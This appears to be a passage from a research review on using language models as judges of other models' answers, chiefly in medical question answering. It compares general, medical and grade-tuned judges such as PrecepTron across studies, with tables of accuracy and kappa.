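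These experiments vary the questions along with the judge's ability to solve them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, kept the source and type of answer the same. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts, for example by reversing a condition or deleting a crucial detail. A small model then tried to repair each answer, once with a hint from a simulated user and once without. This produced 574 pairs in which only the hinted version fixed the error.

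Gemini 3 Flash judged these pairs and, separately, tried to repair the same errors. It picked the right version 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error unaided, and 72.2% when it needed the hint. Some of this gap must reflect the difficulty of the errors, because an error that is hard to repair is probably also hard for any judge to detect. The comparison also depends on another model's decisions about which repairs had worked, though these agreed well with human checks (kappa 0.81).

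### The case that the two abilities are separate

Lin and colleagues conclude the opposite, that judging ability is "largely independent" of answering ability. They base this on the partial correlations introduced earlier. In their three main sets of questions, 25 of the 33 correlations are below 0.3 and none exceeds 0.5. Across all the sets, 71 of 88 correlations are below 0.3, and a few are slightly negative.

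Even a correlation below 0.3 can reflect a difference in judging accuracy that matters in practice. The most reliable figures come from the college-level exam questions, where each judge gave 4,200 verdicts. The eleven partial correlations there range from 0.13 to 0.29 and average 0.23. If 0.23 were an ordinary correlation, a judge that answers 70% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 75% of answers would judge correctly about 82% of the time on questions it can answer and 60% on the rest.

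The result from Don-Yehiya and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If a judge is right 87.7% of the time in one group and 72.2% in the other, the correlation is below 0.2, whatever the sizes of the two groups. Lin and colleagues would call that weak. The two papers differ less on the size of the effect than on how to describe it.

An average can also hide a large effect on some of the answers. In the worked example earlier, the partial correlation was 0.22, although the effect was large on wrong answers and almost zero on right ones. Lin and colleagues' judges were lenient, like the judge in that example, so their low correlations do not rule out a similar pattern.

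The paper's results for wrong answers show how often judges fail to use what they know. On exam questions they had answered correctly themselves, judges scored between 0.46 and 0.75 at judging wrong answers. The paper calls these F1 scores, but F1 can't be calculated from wrong answers alone, so they are presumably the share of wrong answers caught. If so, judges accepted 25% to 54% of the wrong answers to these questions.

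On the three main sets, the share of answers the judges passed exceeded the share that were right by 11.4 to 21.8 percentage points. The excess was 1 to 7 points in school mathematics and 23 to 36 points in creative writing. Answering well did little to prevent this leniency. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the study, passed 19.5 points too many, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B passed 16.9 points too many. Llama would pass about 80% of the answers from a model that is right 60% of the time.

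*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the other main evidence against a close link between answering well and judging well. It uses 2,999 solutions to school mathematics problems, about half of them correct. A judge had to decide whether each solution was right and, if not, find the first wrong step and explain the error. DeepSeek-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet solved nearly as many of the original problems as GPT-4. But their combined scores on the three judging tasks were 29.8 and 23.5, compared with 50.5 for GPT-4 Turbo.

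Much of that gap arises because finding and explaining an error is harder than giving a verdict. On verdicts alone, GPT-4 Turbo scores 81%, DeepSeek-v2 74% and Claude 3 Sonnet 62%, where each score is the average of the model's accuracy on correct and wrong solutions. Lin and colleagues asked only for "correct" or "incorrect", and suggest that this is why they did not see the same drop from answering to judging.

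The school problems had also become too easy to show differences between the models. When all the models score near the top of an exam, their scores cannot predict much about how well they judge, even if answering and judging are closely linked across a wider range of ability. This matters more now than in 2023 because the leading models score near the top of many more exams.

Some models in the same study failed for a reason unrelated to mathematical knowledge. WizardMath, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, accepted 99.3% of correct solutions but caught only 0.5% of wrong ones. MetaMath-70B scored zero. Both had learned the answer format of the original problems so thoroughly that they could not follow instructions to do anything else. Phi-3, a general model with only 3.8 billion parameters, did far better than either.

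### The same models in both roles in medicine

*MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned 44 practice cases for the US clinical skills exam into 1,667 tasks. A model acting as the student questions the patient, chooses physical examinations, closes the consultation and lists possible diagnoses. A model acting as the examiner grades a student's work against reference answers and a marking scheme. The paper compared each examiner model's grades with the average of three experts' grades.

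Six models acted as both student and examiner, and their overall performance in the two roles matched closely. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the three best students and the three best examiners. Claude 3 Sonnet came fourth in both roles, Claude 3 Haiku fifth and GPT-3.5 last. Across the six models, the average of a model's four correlations with the experts correlates with its average student score at 0.98.

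The student and examiner rankings match much less closely within each part of the exam. Their rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, is 0.94 for questioning the patient, 0.43 for closing the consultation, 0.37 for diagnosis and 0.03 for physical examinations. For instance, GPT-4 was the best examiner of physical examinations but ranked fifth of the six as a student. Five of the students scored within four points of one another on that part, so their order means little.

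The design also favours GPT-4. GPT-4 marked all the students, and the expert comparison used only work that GPT-4 had written, so it was grading its own answers. The expert sample was also small, with ten cases in one of the tests.

That test shows that some tasks take more knowledge to judge than others. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4's grades. When given the model answers, the small judge correlated with the experts at 0.93 on both patient questions and physical examinations, about as well as GPT-4. On diagnosis, its correlation stayed below 0.3, against 0.78 for GPT-4. Checking a question against a list of expected questions is mostly matching, but grading a diagnosis involves deciding whether the supporting findings from the history and examination are relevant.

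*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, MedQADE. Its 3,800 questions, each with one missing term, come from flashcards that German medical students use to revise. Five models filled in the missing terms. The researchers chose mostly questions where no model had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word, which makes the set harder than the full collection.

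Ten physicians marked the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two of them marked the answers to each remaining question, and an extra physician joined when the two disagreed. Nine models, including the five that had written the answers, then graded the same answers. The table shows how well those five answered and judged, with the judging figures taken from the 200-question core.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Kappa with physicians | Percent agreement |
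|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 0.595 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.6% | 0.541 | 82.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 0.558 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 0.444 | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.8% | 0.327 | 69.2% |

Across the five models, answering accuracy and kappa have a Pearson correlation of about 0.89 and a rank correlation of 0.9. Ranking the models by percent agreement instead of kappa gives the same order as ranking them by answering accuracy. But with so few models, a rank correlation of 0.9 or higher would occur by chance about one time in 24.

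Accuracy and kappa are less closely related across individual models than the correlation suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the questions was 23 percentage points higher than Gemma 3 27B's, but its kappa was only 0.04 higher, well within the margin of error. The two smallest models were almost equally poor at answering, yet their kappas differed by 0.12. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between these two models and the other three. The small models presumably know less medicine, but they may also be worse at following a page of grading instructions, and five models are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

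The models also worked under different conditions in the two roles. GPT-5 Nano could reason briefly before answering but not before judging, while the reverse was true for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be why GPT-5 Nano was the second-best answerer but ranked third as a judge by kappa.

The biggest limitation is that every judge saw the flashcard's reference answer. In one example from the grading guide, the reference answer is vitamin K, and "phylloquinone" passes because it is the vitamin's chemical name. A judge can match the two names without knowing that the vitamin helps blood clot, which is what the question tested. This helps explain how Gemma 3 4B could agree with physicians on 69% of answers when it got only 18% of the questions right, though a judge that failed every answer would have agreed on roughly 60%.

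Other medical studies suggest that judges rely heavily on the reference when they have one. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, judges relied more on surface overlap with the reference than human experts did, and often failed to notice when an answer was off target. A much stronger model can also be worse at recognising a paraphrase of the reference. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, three models judged whether answers meant the same as the reference. In 27 cases, about half of their disagreements, GPT-5 rejected an answer that two Qwen models accepted. An expert sided with the Qwen models in 23 of these cases, even though one of them has only 4 billion parameters.

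MedQADE and *MedQA-CS* therefore do not show how closely answering and judging ability are related when a medical judge has no reference answer. Evidence from other fields suggests the relationship would be stronger in that case, because the judge would have to work out the answer itself. A direct test would use MedQADE's questions and physicians' marks but hide the flashcard's answer from the judges.

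### If a model can judge, why not let it answer?

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (2025) objects to using models as judges on more basic grounds. It argues that a judge in a specialist field needs its own test of accuracy in that field, so using it to validate other models risks being circular. A model that knew the field well enough to judge, it adds, would be better used to do the work itself. The paper proposes blind comparisons by physicians instead. Its authors work for John Snow Labs, which develops medical language models, and physicians in their comparisons preferred the company's small model to GPT-4o on several measures. This commercial interest is worth knowing about but is no reason to dismiss the argument.

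The objection is strongest when a reference-free judge is much better than the answerer. A hospital that trusts a large model to catch every error in a small model's advice should ask why the large model is not writing the advice. There may be good reasons, such as cost, speed or rules about where patient data can go. The judge might also check only a few hundred answers before the system goes into use, while the system has to answer thousands of questions a day.

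The argument fails where judging takes less knowledge than answering. In MedQADE, a model that could answer fewer than one in five questions still agreed with physicians about most of the answers it judged, because it had the reference answers. A reward model only produces scores, so it cannot replace the answerer.

Even without a reference answer, a judge can be useful when it answers questions less accurately than the model it checks. Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge would answer 70% correctly. Suppose also that the judge passes 70% of the model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it passes 56 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 90% of the passed answers are right. Letting the judge answer instead would lower accuracy from 80% to 70%. The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes. If the judge also passed 70%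 of the wrong answers, accuracy among the passed answers would stay at 80%.

A simpler way to address the worry about circularity is to have physicians mark a sample of answers, then let the judge grade the rest if it agrees with them closely enough on the sample. This still requires experts, but far less of their time.

### What an exam score can tell someone choosing a judge

An exam score is most useful for ruling models out. If a model will judge without a reference answer and does little better than guessing on questions like those it will grade, its verdicts are probably worthless. The exam questions need to come from the same part of the field, because DeepSeek-V4-flash was a good judge in one subject and a bad one in another. A large difference in scores can also help in choosing between models. If one answers 20% of such questions correctly and another answers 60%, someone choosing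 between them should start with the second.

Small differences in how well good models answer questions predict very little about how well they judge. Results from Claude, the small open models and the top three models in MedQADE all suggest that a lead of several points, or even twenty, may not carry over to judging. Licensing exam scores are a particularly poor predictor because the exams test different work from judging. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) notes that models do well on such exams, but that researchers have done less to test how they evaluate free-text clinical answers.

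Many of a judge's mistakes have little to do with the knowledge that exams measure. Li and colleagues describe how judges of diagnosis codes confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and misread terms in their instructions. These errors made the graded models look better than they were. A model can define diabetes correctly and still misapply a rule about when to count it as a new diagnosis.

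An exam score also doesn't predict how strict a judge will be. Lin and colleagues' judges were too lenient, but several of those that Zeng and colleagues tested were far too harsh, and changing the prompt could make a harsh judge too lenient. The table shows the effect of adding three worked examples of grading to the prompt.

| Judge | Correct solutions passed, without and with examples | Wrong solutions caught, without and with examples |
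|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70% → 83% | 92% → 84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35% → 88% | 90% → 45% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% → 99% | 52% → 8% |

Claude 3 Sonnet went from rejecting most correct solutions to accepting most wrong ones, with no change in its mathematical ability. Anyone choosing a judge therefore has to test it with the exact prompt they will use, on a set of answers that includes many wrong ones.

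## Choosing a medical specialist model or a general one as judge

A judge can specialise in medicine in two ways. A domain-adapted model has had further training on medical texts or questions, which should add knowledge. It might learn, for example, that a severe reaction to a wasp sting calls for epinephrine first. A grade-tuned judge has had further training on answers that experts have graded, which should teach it to grade as they do. This could include how strictly a particular group of physicians marks a reply that names epinephrine but leaves out the dose.

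Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed for their MedJUDGE framework, 43 used judges with no medical specialisation. The other six count as specialised only under a broad definition, because some of them gave a general model an expert persona or a prompt written for radiology instead of training it.

### A medical judge against three general ones

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari et al., 2026) makes one of the most direct comparisons of medical and general judges. Five small models each answered 100 open medical questions in French, and a physician decided whether each of the 500 answers was equivalent to the reference answer. Several judge models then made the same decision, also using the reference. They included MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of its open model Gemma 3, and three general models: the open Qwen-80B and the commercial Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

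The physician accepted only 150 answers, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 70% of the time. The published precision and recall also show how many answers each judge passed. GPT-5.1, for example, passed 48 (32%) of the 150 correct answers. Those 48 were 76.2% of all the answers it passed, so it passed 63 in total. The same calculation works for the other judges, and kappa can be calculated from the counts.

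| Judge | Answers passed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 207 | 52.2% | 72.0% | 0.605 | 71.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen-80B | 130 | 64.6% | 56.0% | 0.600 | 77.6% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 101 | 65.3% | 44.0% | 0.526 | 76.2% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63 | 76.2% | 32.0% | 0.451 | 76.6% | 0.33 |
| Judge that rejects everything | 0 | – | 0% | 0 | 70.0% | 0 |

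The ranking of the judges depends on the measure. MedGemma comes first on F1 but last on accuracy. Its accuracy is less than two percentage points higher than that of a judge that rejects every answer. GPT-5.1 comes second on accuracy and last on F1 and kappa. Qwen-80B leads on accuracy and kappa, and nearly matches MedGemma on F1. Belmadani and colleagues rank MedGemma and Qwen-80B highest, mainly because of their F1 and correlation with the physician. F1 is a poor guide here, because a judge that passed all 500 answers would score 0.46, slightly more than GPT-5.1.

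MedGemma accepted 99 of the 350 wrong answers, while GPT-5.1 accepted only 15. But GPT-5.1 also rejected 102 of the 150 correct answers, compared with 42 for MedGemma. Someone screening advice before patients see it might still prefer GPT-5.1 because it lets fewer wrong answers through. Both models would mislead someone estimating how often the answerers are right, since the physician accepted 30% of the answers, MedGemma 41% and GPT-5.1 13%. Qwen-80B came closest to the physician, with 26%.

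These results don't show whether medical training made MedGemma a better judge, because they don't include a comparison with Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size and family. With 500 answers, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.09, so the ranking of the four judges is also uncertain.

The physician's verdicts are also open to question. A second clinician regraded only ten answers and agreed on nine. The one question the paper prints in full asks how to perform indirect laryngoscopy, a way of viewing the voice box. The reference answer lists a mirror and a flexible scope passed through the nose. The physician accepted a long answer that calls for an otoscope, an instrument for looking into ears. A judge that rejected this answer would be counted as wrong, so GPT-5.1 may look too strict partly because the physician was too lenient.

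### How verdicts change with the answerer

Each of the five answerers wrote 100 answers, and Belmadani and colleagues report precision and recall separately for each answerer. The table shows how many answers the physician and each judge accepted, calculated from those figures. Two of the answerers had further training that made their answers much shorter.

| Answerer | Average length in characters | Physician | MedGemma-27B | Qwen-80B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
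|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,620 | 37 | 65 | 38 | 33 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,853 | 35 | 48 | 29 | 26 | 10 |
| MedGemma-4B | 1,909 | 34 | 48 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama 13B, further trained | 121 | 29 | 26 | 20 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen 4B, further trained | 296 | 15 | 20 | 13 | 11 | 10 |

Three of the judges would seriously mislead someone comparing these answerers. The physician rated Qwen3-4B 8 points above the further-trained Llama, but MedGemma-27B put the gap at 39 points. GPT-5.1 rated Gemma 3 4B and the further-trained Qwen equally, although the physician accepted more than twice as many of Gemma's answers. Gemini ranked the further-trained Llama below the further-trained Qwen, the reverse of the physician's order. Only Qwen-80B roughly matched the physician's order and the gaps between answerers.

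Answer length seems to explain MedGemma's errors. It accepted 161 of the 300 long answers, while the physician accepted 106. A long answer is more likely to mention the expected point somewhere, and the judges' instructions allowed additional details. Of the 200 short answers, MedGemma accepted 46 and the physician accepted 44, but only 23 answers were accepted by both.

Belmadani and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 and Gemini tend to reject correct answers that are short. This fits Gemini's results on Llama, since it accepted 7 of Llama's 29 correct answers. It fits GPT-5.1's results less well, because that model accepted similar shares of Llama's correct answers (8 of 29) and Gemma's much longer ones (10 of 35).

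They also report that MedGemma was the most consistent judge across answering models and that Qwen-80B was biased towards its own family. The counts support neither claim very well. Depending on the answering model, MedGemma passed between 3 fewer and 28 more answers than the physician. Qwen-80B had its highest F1 on answers from Qwen3-4B, but so did MedGemma and GPT-5.1. Qwen-80B passed 38 of Qwen3-4B's answers and the physician passed 37, so it was hardly lenient towards that model, though it was stricter than the physician with the Llama and Gemma models.

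### A closer test of medical training

*LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of medical training, because one of its judges, OpenBioLLM-70B, is a medically trained version of another, Llama 3 70B. The judges graded 1,080 answers to questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website, without reference answers. Three people with clinical or public health training had labelled each answer on eight criteria, and the researchers took the median label as correct. The table covers five of the criteria. Its last column shows how often a judge would be right if it gave every answer the mildest label, such as "no harm".

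| Criterion | Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM-70B | Mildest label every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 98% | 99% | 95.3% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 96% | 97% | 79.0% |
| Missing content | 79% | 89% | 85.9% |
| Extent of possible harm | 91% | 57% | 99.2% |
| Likelihood of possible harm | 93% | 57% | 100% |

The medical model, OpenBioLLM, was ten points better at noticing missing content but much worse at judging harm. The annotators rated the likelihood of harm as low for every answer, so OpenBioLLM must have overstated it for 43% of them, and Med42-8B, a smaller medical judge, for 26%. A hospital might accept some false alarms, but it would need to know that the judge also catches real dangers. These answers can't be used to test that, because the annotators judged that fewer than 1% of them could cause even moderate harm.

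Two further problems weaken the comparison. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.27 for the extent of harm and 0.03 for scientific consensus, although the scarcity of bad answers lowers such figures. The paper also reports identical results on all eight criteria for Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, a model tuned for grading. Two different models are very unlikely to match so exactly, so one of the two columns may be a mistake.

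To check that the judges were not approving everything, Diekmann and colleagues had ChatGPT write 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus. The judges caught all but one, which claimed that Kyasanur Forest disease, an infection found in India, spreads through dairy products. The claim is believable because unpasteurised milk does carry several other infections. Medical specialist models did not reliably reject it.

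*MedTutor* (2026) is slightly more favourable to using a medical model as judge. It describes a system that writes teaching material from medical cases. Three radiologists scored output from two models, and then MedGemma-27B, a medical model, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small general one, scored the same output.

| Writer | Radiologists | MedGemma-27B as judge | GPT-4.1-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.44 | 3.70 | 4.34 |
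| MedGemma-27B | 3.65 | 3.99 | 4.53 |

Both judges were too generous, but MedGemma's average scores were much closer to the radiologists', even when it graded its own work. However, an average can be close even when the individual scores are wrong, and both judges preferred the same writer as the radiologists did.

### Medical products as answerers

Companies also sell medical question-answering systems to physicians, and one might expect these to have more medical knowledge than a general model. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Vishwanath and colleagues compared two of them, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. Dennstädt reports the results in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise.

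| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 licensing-style questions | 97.4% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| 500 HealthBench tasks, out of 100 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| 100 real physicians' queries, from 1 to 4 | 3.62 | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

Twelve physicians graded the answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written them. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of those queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, which may account for part of its low score. The physicians found no significant difference in safety.

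Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions from the physicians' own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate.

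OpenEvidence ran the survey using questions from its own users, which may favour it. Only 1.8% of the physicians it emailed responded. However, OpenEvidence also won by 14.1 points on accuracy on a smaller set of questions from HealthBench. The queries in the *Nature Medicine* study came from physicians using a version of ChatGPT at one New York hospital, which could favour general models. Spichak, reporting on the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, notes a shortage of independent evaluations.

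We can learn little about judging from either result, because nobody asked the medical products to grade anything. Feng and colleagues did have the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ordered the other systems differently. The average rank correlation with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers highly. With only four systems to rank, swapping one pair lowers this correlation by about 0.33.

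### Training a judge on physicians' grades

A judge with enough medical knowledge may still grade more strictly or leniently than the physicians it stands in for. Grade-tuning addresses this difference. Buckley and colleagues measured the difference with GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of graded answers, then trained a judge called PrecepTron to correct it.

GRAND-ROUNDS contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave in seven studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Buckley and colleagues tested judges on five kinds of task:

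- Published cases: listing possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.
- Landmark cases: setting out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, marked out of 19.
- Management cases: deciding on tests and treatment.
- Consultation notes: summarising a case and explaining the likely diagnosis.
- Emergency cases: diagnosing real patients in a Boston emergency department.

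A judge's score counted as accurate if it differed from the physicians' score by at most one point on the five-point diagnosis scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks. The researchers also calculated weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones. The table gives accuracy and then weighted kappa, and its last column shows how well physicians agreed with one another on answers that at least two of them had scored.

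| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 74% / 0.56 | 83% / 0.62 | 87% / 0.65 | 82% / 0.55 | 92% / 0.71 | 92% / 0.68 |
| Landmark cases | 28% / 0.48 | 68% / 0.80 | 30% / 0.54 | 46% / 0.62 | 61% / 0.80 | 67% / 0.92 |
| Management cases | 84% / 0.88 | 80% / 0.88 | 71% / 0.86 | 72% / 0.75 | 80% / 0.78 | 95% / 0.90 |
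| Consultation notes | 82% / 0.81 | 78% / 0.71 | 75% / 0.58 | 76% / 0.54 | 81% / 0.80 | 77% / 0.83 |
| Emergency cases | 91% / 0.77 | 86% / 0.73 | 87% / 0.72 | 87% / 0.68 | 91% / 0.60 | 88% / 0.66 |

The study tested eight untuned judges, including four small open models that the table leaves out. None matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks, and the three commercial models also disagreed with one another. On the Landmark cases, the physicians gave an average of 74% of the available marks. Gemini also gave 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Claude was the harshest of the three commercial judges on the published cases and the most lenient on the emergency cases, so users can't allow for a fixed level of strictness in advance.

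Much of the disagreement on the Landmark cases probably arose because Claude scored more strictly than the physicians. Its average was 17 points below theirs, outside the 10% margin, so a typical score from Claude would count as wrong even if it ranked the answers correctly. Adding a constant to Claude's scores might therefore improve agreement without any training. Buckley and colleagues do not report trying this.

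### How PrecepTron learns to grade

PrecepTron starts from Qwen3-32B, an open general model with 32 billion parameters. Using low-rank adaptation, the researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights to reproduce the physicians' scores. They trained a separate set for each marking scheme. The published and emergency cases shared a set because physicians score both on the same scale.

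The training needed only 2 to 46 cases per task. For the Landmark cases, the researchers used 93 answers to two cases. They tested the judge on different cases, so it could not succeed by remembering the right diagnosis.

Good answers outnumbered bad ones in the training data, and a judge trained on such data can learn to give nearly everything a high score. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the training answers into low, middle and high scores and repeated answers from the rarer groups up to five times each. Without this step, accuracy on the consultation notes hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

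Training raised accuracy on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy rose most on the Landmark cases, from 46% to 61%, though untuned Gemini reached 68% there. Kappa rose on four tasks but fell from 0.68 to 0.60 on the emergency cases. By accuracy, PrecepTron matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement on three of the five tasks, but by kappa it did so only on the published cases.

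PrecepTron is much better than the model it started from, but its lead over the best commercial judge, Gemini, is less clear. Averaged over the five tasks, PrecepTron has an accuracy of 81% and a kappa of 0.74, while Gemini, with no tuning, has 79% and 0.75. Choosing Gemini would have worked about as well as training a judge, but choosing Claude would have given far worse results on the Landmark cases. Users could have learned this beforehand only by comparing the judges' scores with physicians' scores.

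The Landmark and management results also depend on very few cases. The 185 Landmark answers in the test all concern the same four patients, and the management test covers three. The published margins of error are calculated as if the answers or summed case scores were independent, so they probably understate how much the results would change with other patients.

A cheaper alternative to tuning is to put graded examples in the prompt. When Buckley and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five examples, its accuracy on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. They also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the version whose scores best match the physicians', and accuracy on the management cases fell from 72% to 63%. Neither method improved results consistently, so they recommend tuning when a judge isn't accurate enough. But they tried both methods only on Qwen3-32B, and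 a stronger commercial model might make better use of examples. Five examples also contain far less information than the dozens of scores used for tuning.

### A judge that shares its panel's standards

Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to regrade the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. The new grades reproduced the main findings of all five studies. These included Kanjee and colleagues' 2023 finding that GPT-4 did well on difficult published cases, and Brodeur and colleagues' 2026 finding that diagnoses in the emergency department became more accurate between triage and admission.

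This shows that PrecepTron can replace the original physicians for more grading of the same kind, but not that the physicians were right, because PrecepTron learned from their scores and reproduces their standards and biases. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that a hospital could use it to train a judge to its own physicians' standards, by having them grade a small set of answers. A hospital could also check whether a study's conclusion holds when specialists set the standard instead of generalists.

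One of PrecepTron's grades shows how an inherited standard can lead to error. To find out how much of a case GPT-5 needs to read, the researchers showed it only the opening words and had PrecepTron grade its guesses. The opening words described a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue, and GPT-5 suggested three causes, all involving an abnormal heart rhythm. The real diagnosis was a hole between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier procedure to treat such a rhythm. PrecepTron gave full marks, which are meant for lists that include the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call the grade borderline and suggest that it may reflect lenient grading by physicians in the training data.

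### A much smaller tuned judge

Belmadani and colleagues tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a model with only 3.8 billion parameters. Before training, it was a very poor judge that passed 409 of the 500 French answers, but its F1 was 0.526, the same as Gemini's.

They started with 100 answers that the physician had graded. They added 42 wrong answers by swapping answers between questions and 42 correct ones by having GPT-4o paraphrase the reference. They first trained Phi to reproduce the correct verdicts. They then had it produce several verdicts for each answer, rewarding right ones and penalising wrong ones.

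| Version of Phi-3.5-mini | Correct answers passed, out of 150 | Wrong answers rejected, out of 350 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 147 | 88 | 47.0% | 0.15 |
| After copying verdicts | 137 | 134 | 54.2% | 0.21 |
| After practice with rewards | 95 | 262 | 71.4% | 0.36 |

The fully trained Phi caught three times as many wrong answers as the original. It also rejected 52 correct answers that the original had accepted, so much of the change was a shift towards strictness. Its kappa rose close to those of the much larger judges, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points above that of a judge that rejects everything. The improvement in F1 was too small to rule out chance. When the researchers skipped the copying stage and trained Phi with rewards alone, it still accepted 219 wrong answers.

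### Where tuned judges stop working

A model trained to grade answers may do well only on the kind of grading it was trained for. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four such judges from 2023 on one another's tests, and each did best on its own kind of task. Prometheus, for example, was trained to score single answers. On its own test, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the correct scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When choosing the better of two answers, however, it agreed with people only 29% of the time. Agreement rose to 45% when Prometheus scored each answer separately and the scores were compared, compared with 76% for GPT-4.

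Good writing also easily misled the tuned judges. Huang and colleagues gave them pairs in which the wrong answer was more fluent or more detailed than the right one. On four sets of such pairs, none of the tuned judges chose correctly more than 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 was right at least 64% of the time on every set. The confident antihistamine answer to the wasp sting is a medical example of this kind of wrong answer.

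When Huang and colleagues asked two of the judges to look specifically for false statements or toxic language, the judges did about as well as with their original prompts. The researchers concluded that tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task. As further evidence, they trained a much smaller model that can only assign labels, and it did nearly as well as the tuned language models on most of the tests.

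These judges are old, and PrecepTron partly allows for the problem by using separate weights for each marking scheme. A hospital that adopts it for consultation notes should not expect the same weights to work for discharge letters, and would need new grades for any new marking scheme.

A judge trained on one set of models' answers may be less accurate on answers from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The judges had to choose the right answer from a pair, in advanced mathematics and in a broad set of exam subjects. In the mathematics experiments, every judge did worse on the newer models' answers. Training on the newer answers helped, and those judges still handled the older ones reasonably well. All the judges also lost some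 accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

This matters in medicine because hospitals replace their models often. A judge tuned on older models' answers may become less accurate while the answers become harder to judge. Buckley and colleagues divided their data by case, so answers from the same AI model could appear in both training and testing. Their main results therefore give little evidence of how well PrecepTron would grade answers from a model that was not in its training data.

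### Privacy, cost and the choice of judge

Patient privacy can rule out a commercial model as judge, however accurate it is. Commercial models usually run on the provider's computers, and some hospitals do not allow patient data to leave their own systems. Buckley and colleagues could not send the text of the emergency cases to outside services, so they left those cases out of a test of whether commercial judges favour their own answers.

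Privacy is a reason to choose a model that can run inside the hospital, but not necessarily a medical one. Anyone can download the general models Qwen3-32B and Qwen-80B, as well as the medical model MedGemma. A model's size affects the cost of running it. PrecepTron needs one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, MedGemma-27B takes up 54 gigabytes and also fits on one such processor. Qwen-80B takes up 160 gigabytes and needs at least two, unless the hospital compresses it.

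The case for a specialist judge is still weak. MedGemma-27B performed about as well as a general model three times its size, so it is a reasonable candidate for a hospital with one processor. But OpenBioLLM labelled as harmful many answers that annotators considered harmless, and neither study shows a clear overall benefit from medical training. A hospital considering such a model should also test the general model it came from. If both agree equally well with its physicians, the general model may be the better choice, because specialised training can damage a model's ability to follow new grading instructions, as it did for the mathematics model WizardMath.

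A commercial general model is the easiest to start with because it needs no training or special hardware. One of the three in GRAND-ROUNDS did about as well as the tuned judge, but the user still has to find out which model performs well and how strict it is on their task. Huang and colleagues add that the inner workings of commercial models are hidden, which makes grades hard to reproduce.

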